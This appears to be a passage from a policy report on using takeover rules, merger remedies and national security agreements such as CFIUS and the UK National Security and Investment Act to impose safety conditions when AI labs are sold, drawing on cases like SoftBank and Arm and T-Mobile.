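Britain's Takeover Panel, which regulates bids mainly for publicly traded companies, requires bidders to be honest with shareholders and staff about their plans, whether or not the takeover would harm competition.

In September 2009 the American food company Kraft said it believed it could keep Cadbury's Somerdale factory near Bristol open if it bought the British chocolate maker. Cadbury had planned to close the factory and move production to Poland. Kraft won control on 2 February 2010 and announced a week later that Somerdale would close, with the loss of about 400 jobs. It said Cadbury's move to Poland had turned out to be too far advanced to reverse.

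The Panel publicly criticized Kraft that May. It accepted that Kraft had believed its statement, but found that Kraft had no reasonable basis for the belief because it did not know the details of Cadbury's plans. Kraft faced no fine and did not have to reopen the factory. From September 2011 the Panel required bidders to explain their plans for staff and sites, and normally held them to those statements for a year.

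A second bid showed the limits of that rule. In 2014 the American drug company Pfizer tried to buy AstraZeneca and offered five-year promises on British research jobs, but members of Parliament doubted that anyone could enforce them. The bid failed. In January 2015 the Panel began to distinguish between statements of intention, which a bidder must make honestly, and post-offer undertakings, which it must keep. An undertaking must be specific enough to check objectively. The Panel can demand written reports, require an independent supervisor, and ask a court to enforce the promise.

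SoftBank gave the first major undertakings when it bought the chip designer Arm for £24 billion in September 2016. It promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and to at least double its British workforce within five years. SoftBank had to report to the Panel and said it had met its targets. The Panel took no action.

SoftBank's undertakings on Arm lapsed in September 2021. Six months later Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its staff worldwide, mostly in Britain and the United States. Its headquarters stayed in Cambridge. The end of the undertakings may not have caused the cuts, which also followed the collapse of a plan to sell Arm to Nvidia, but SoftBank was no longer bound by its commitments on British jobs when it approved them.

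SoftBank kept a promise that could be checked against payroll records. A lab's buyer could make a similar promise about the number of full-time safety engineers or the share of computing power reserved for testing. The buyer might fill the posts with people who had no influence, but the Panel's method would at least stop it from quietly closing the team.

However, the method would rarely apply to labs. The Panel's rules did not cover DeepMind in 2014 because its shares had never traded publicly, and they don't cover American companies such as Anthropic. The Panel also can't require a bidder to give undertakings. The bidder decides what to promise and for how long, although Arm's board and the British government could press SoftBank for better terms.

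### Security agreements and the fine on T-Mobile

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review a foreign company's purchase of an American one for national security risks. If it finds a risk that conditions could reduce, it negotiates a mitigation agreement. The president can block the deal if that fails.

These agreements can require a government-approved security officer, limit who may see certain data or enter certain buildings, and restrict which directors may discuss sensitive work. Outside auditors and government agencies check compliance, often for as long as the foreign owner remains. By the end of 2023, the committee was monitoring more than 200 agreements.

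T-Mobile, an American phone company controlled by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a national security agreement with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States in 2018 as part of its plan to buy Sprint. After the merger closed in April 2020, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the government's investigation. In August 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty, its largest until then. T-Mobile blamed technical problems in combining the two companies and said the data, which came from a small number of law enforcement requests, never left the law enforcement community.

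The fine equaled less than three days of T-Mobile's 2023 profit. It was still unusual, since the committee issued only two penalties between 1975 and 2022. The maximum penalty has since risen and can reach the full value of the deal. T-Mobile's explanation is also relevant to AI labs, because a buyer that combines two computer systems may unintentionally weaken the protection of model weights.

The Justice Department also attached a competition condition to the Sprint merger. To avoid losing one of four national phone networks, it made the companies sell customers and radio spectrum to Dish, a satellite television company that would build a replacement. In 2025 Dish's parent agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX and gave up on running a full network of its own. This structural remedy had failed within about five years, while the security agreement was still in force.

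### Whether security review suits AI safety better

National security law suits this purpose better than competition law because officials can act on a danger to the public without showing that prices would rise. They can also demand continuing access to a company's systems, which anyone checking a safety framework would need.

| | Merger remedy | Post-offer undertaking | US security agreement | UK security order |
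|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for conditions | Harm to competition | None; the bidder volunteers | Risk from a foreign owner | Risk to national security from any buyer |
| Usual length | One-time sale, or about ten years for conduct | Chosen by the bidder | Often until the committee ends it | Until a minister changes it |
| Can the public read it? | Mostly | Yes | Rarely | A summary |
| Could it cover a license-and-hire deal? | Sometimes | No | Perhaps, if the hiring company is foreign | Perhaps |

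The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States had no power over Microsoft's deal with Inflection or SpaceX's with xAI, because the buyers were American. Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since 2022, covers British buyers as well as foreign ones, and assets such as algorithms and source code. Companies must notify the government before buying firms in 17 sensitive fields, including some kinds of AI. If DeepMind's founders had sold to Google under this law, ministers could have considered setting conditions of their own.

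Security officials may, however, want fewer limits on a model's use for surveillance or weapons, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A defense ministry negotiating a lab's sale might insist on strong protection for the weights but weaker limits on the model's military use. Most American agreements are secret, so such a bargain would be hard to discover.

Officials may also be unable to check the technology. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, spent years negotiating an agreement to wall off American users' data and let the software company Oracle inspect the app. The US government rejected it partly because it could not verify compliance. TikTok had about two billion lines of source code, and Oracle estimated that reviewing them would take three years. Nobody can read a frontier model's weights the way inspectors can read source code, so an agreement would have to rely on testing the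 model and supervising the people who run it.

A workable safety agreement might borrow the security officer and outside auditor from the American model but give enforcement to an agency that doesn't buy AI for military use. The agreement would also need to be public.

### Deals that merger review can't reach

No authority appears to have attached AI safety conditions to a merger in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's restructuring was the closest case, but its conditions came from charity law. The CMA looked at Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic in 2024 and finished examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in March 2025. It decided that none of them was a merger it could investigate.

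A competition authority would have little reason to attach conditions to most deals between a lab and a richer company. For example, SpaceX did not compete with xAI, and Musk already controlled both. An authority could argue that safety is a kind of quality on which labs compete, and that a merger would weaken this competition. This argument would be stronger for reliability, which customers notice, than for tests of catastrophic risks. Kwoka criticizes American guidelines for neglecting mergers' effects on quality and innovation even in ordinary industries.

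Buyers might also argue that a merger should be approved because it would improve security. Authorities have heard many similar claims about other benefits. Kwoka cites research in which the average cost saving from mergers was below 1%, and thinks companies should have to prove the benefits they promise. Authorities could reasonably ask a buyer that expects to improve a lab's security to put the improvement in writing.

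Authorities may never get to review license-and-hire deals. American companies must report large purchases of shares or assets in advance, but a non-exclusive license like Microsoft's from Inflection generally doesn't count as such a purchase. The European Commission, like the CMA, considered Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team a merger, but Inflection was too small for an automatic EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to examine the deal, then withdrew their requests after the EU's top court ruled in September 2024 that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Germany's authority agreed that such a deal could be a merger but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for it to review the deal.

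Financial distress weakens an authority's position even when it can review a deal. If a company would otherwise collapse, the competition it provides would disappear anyway, so the authority has less reason to object to a rescue. Companies must usually prove that failure is near and that they have looked for a buyer that would harm competition less. In April 2020 the CMA provisionally cleared Amazon's investment in the food delivery company Deliveroo because Deliveroo said it would not survive the pandemic without the money. By June Deliveroo's finances had recovered and the CMA dropped that reasoning, though it later approved the deal on other grounds. A lab's prospects can change as quickly, and its researchers could leave during the weeks an authority spends checking its accounts.

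A government has more leverage in a rescue when it provides the money. In 2008 British ministers let Lloyds take over HBOS, a failing bank, although the competition authority had warned that the merger would harm customers. Lloyds then needed a bailout. As a condition of approving the state aid, the European Commission made Lloyds sell more than 600 branches. Any government asked to lend money or computing power to a failing lab could set safety terms in the same way.

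Ministers were able to approve the Lloyds merger because they had added the stability of the financial system to the short list of public interests that can override a competition decision. British law lets them extend that list by an order that Parliament approves. They could add AI safety, which would let them set conditions on a lab's sale even if the sale did not harm competition. There appears to be no detailed public proposal to do this, or to add a similar test to American merger law.
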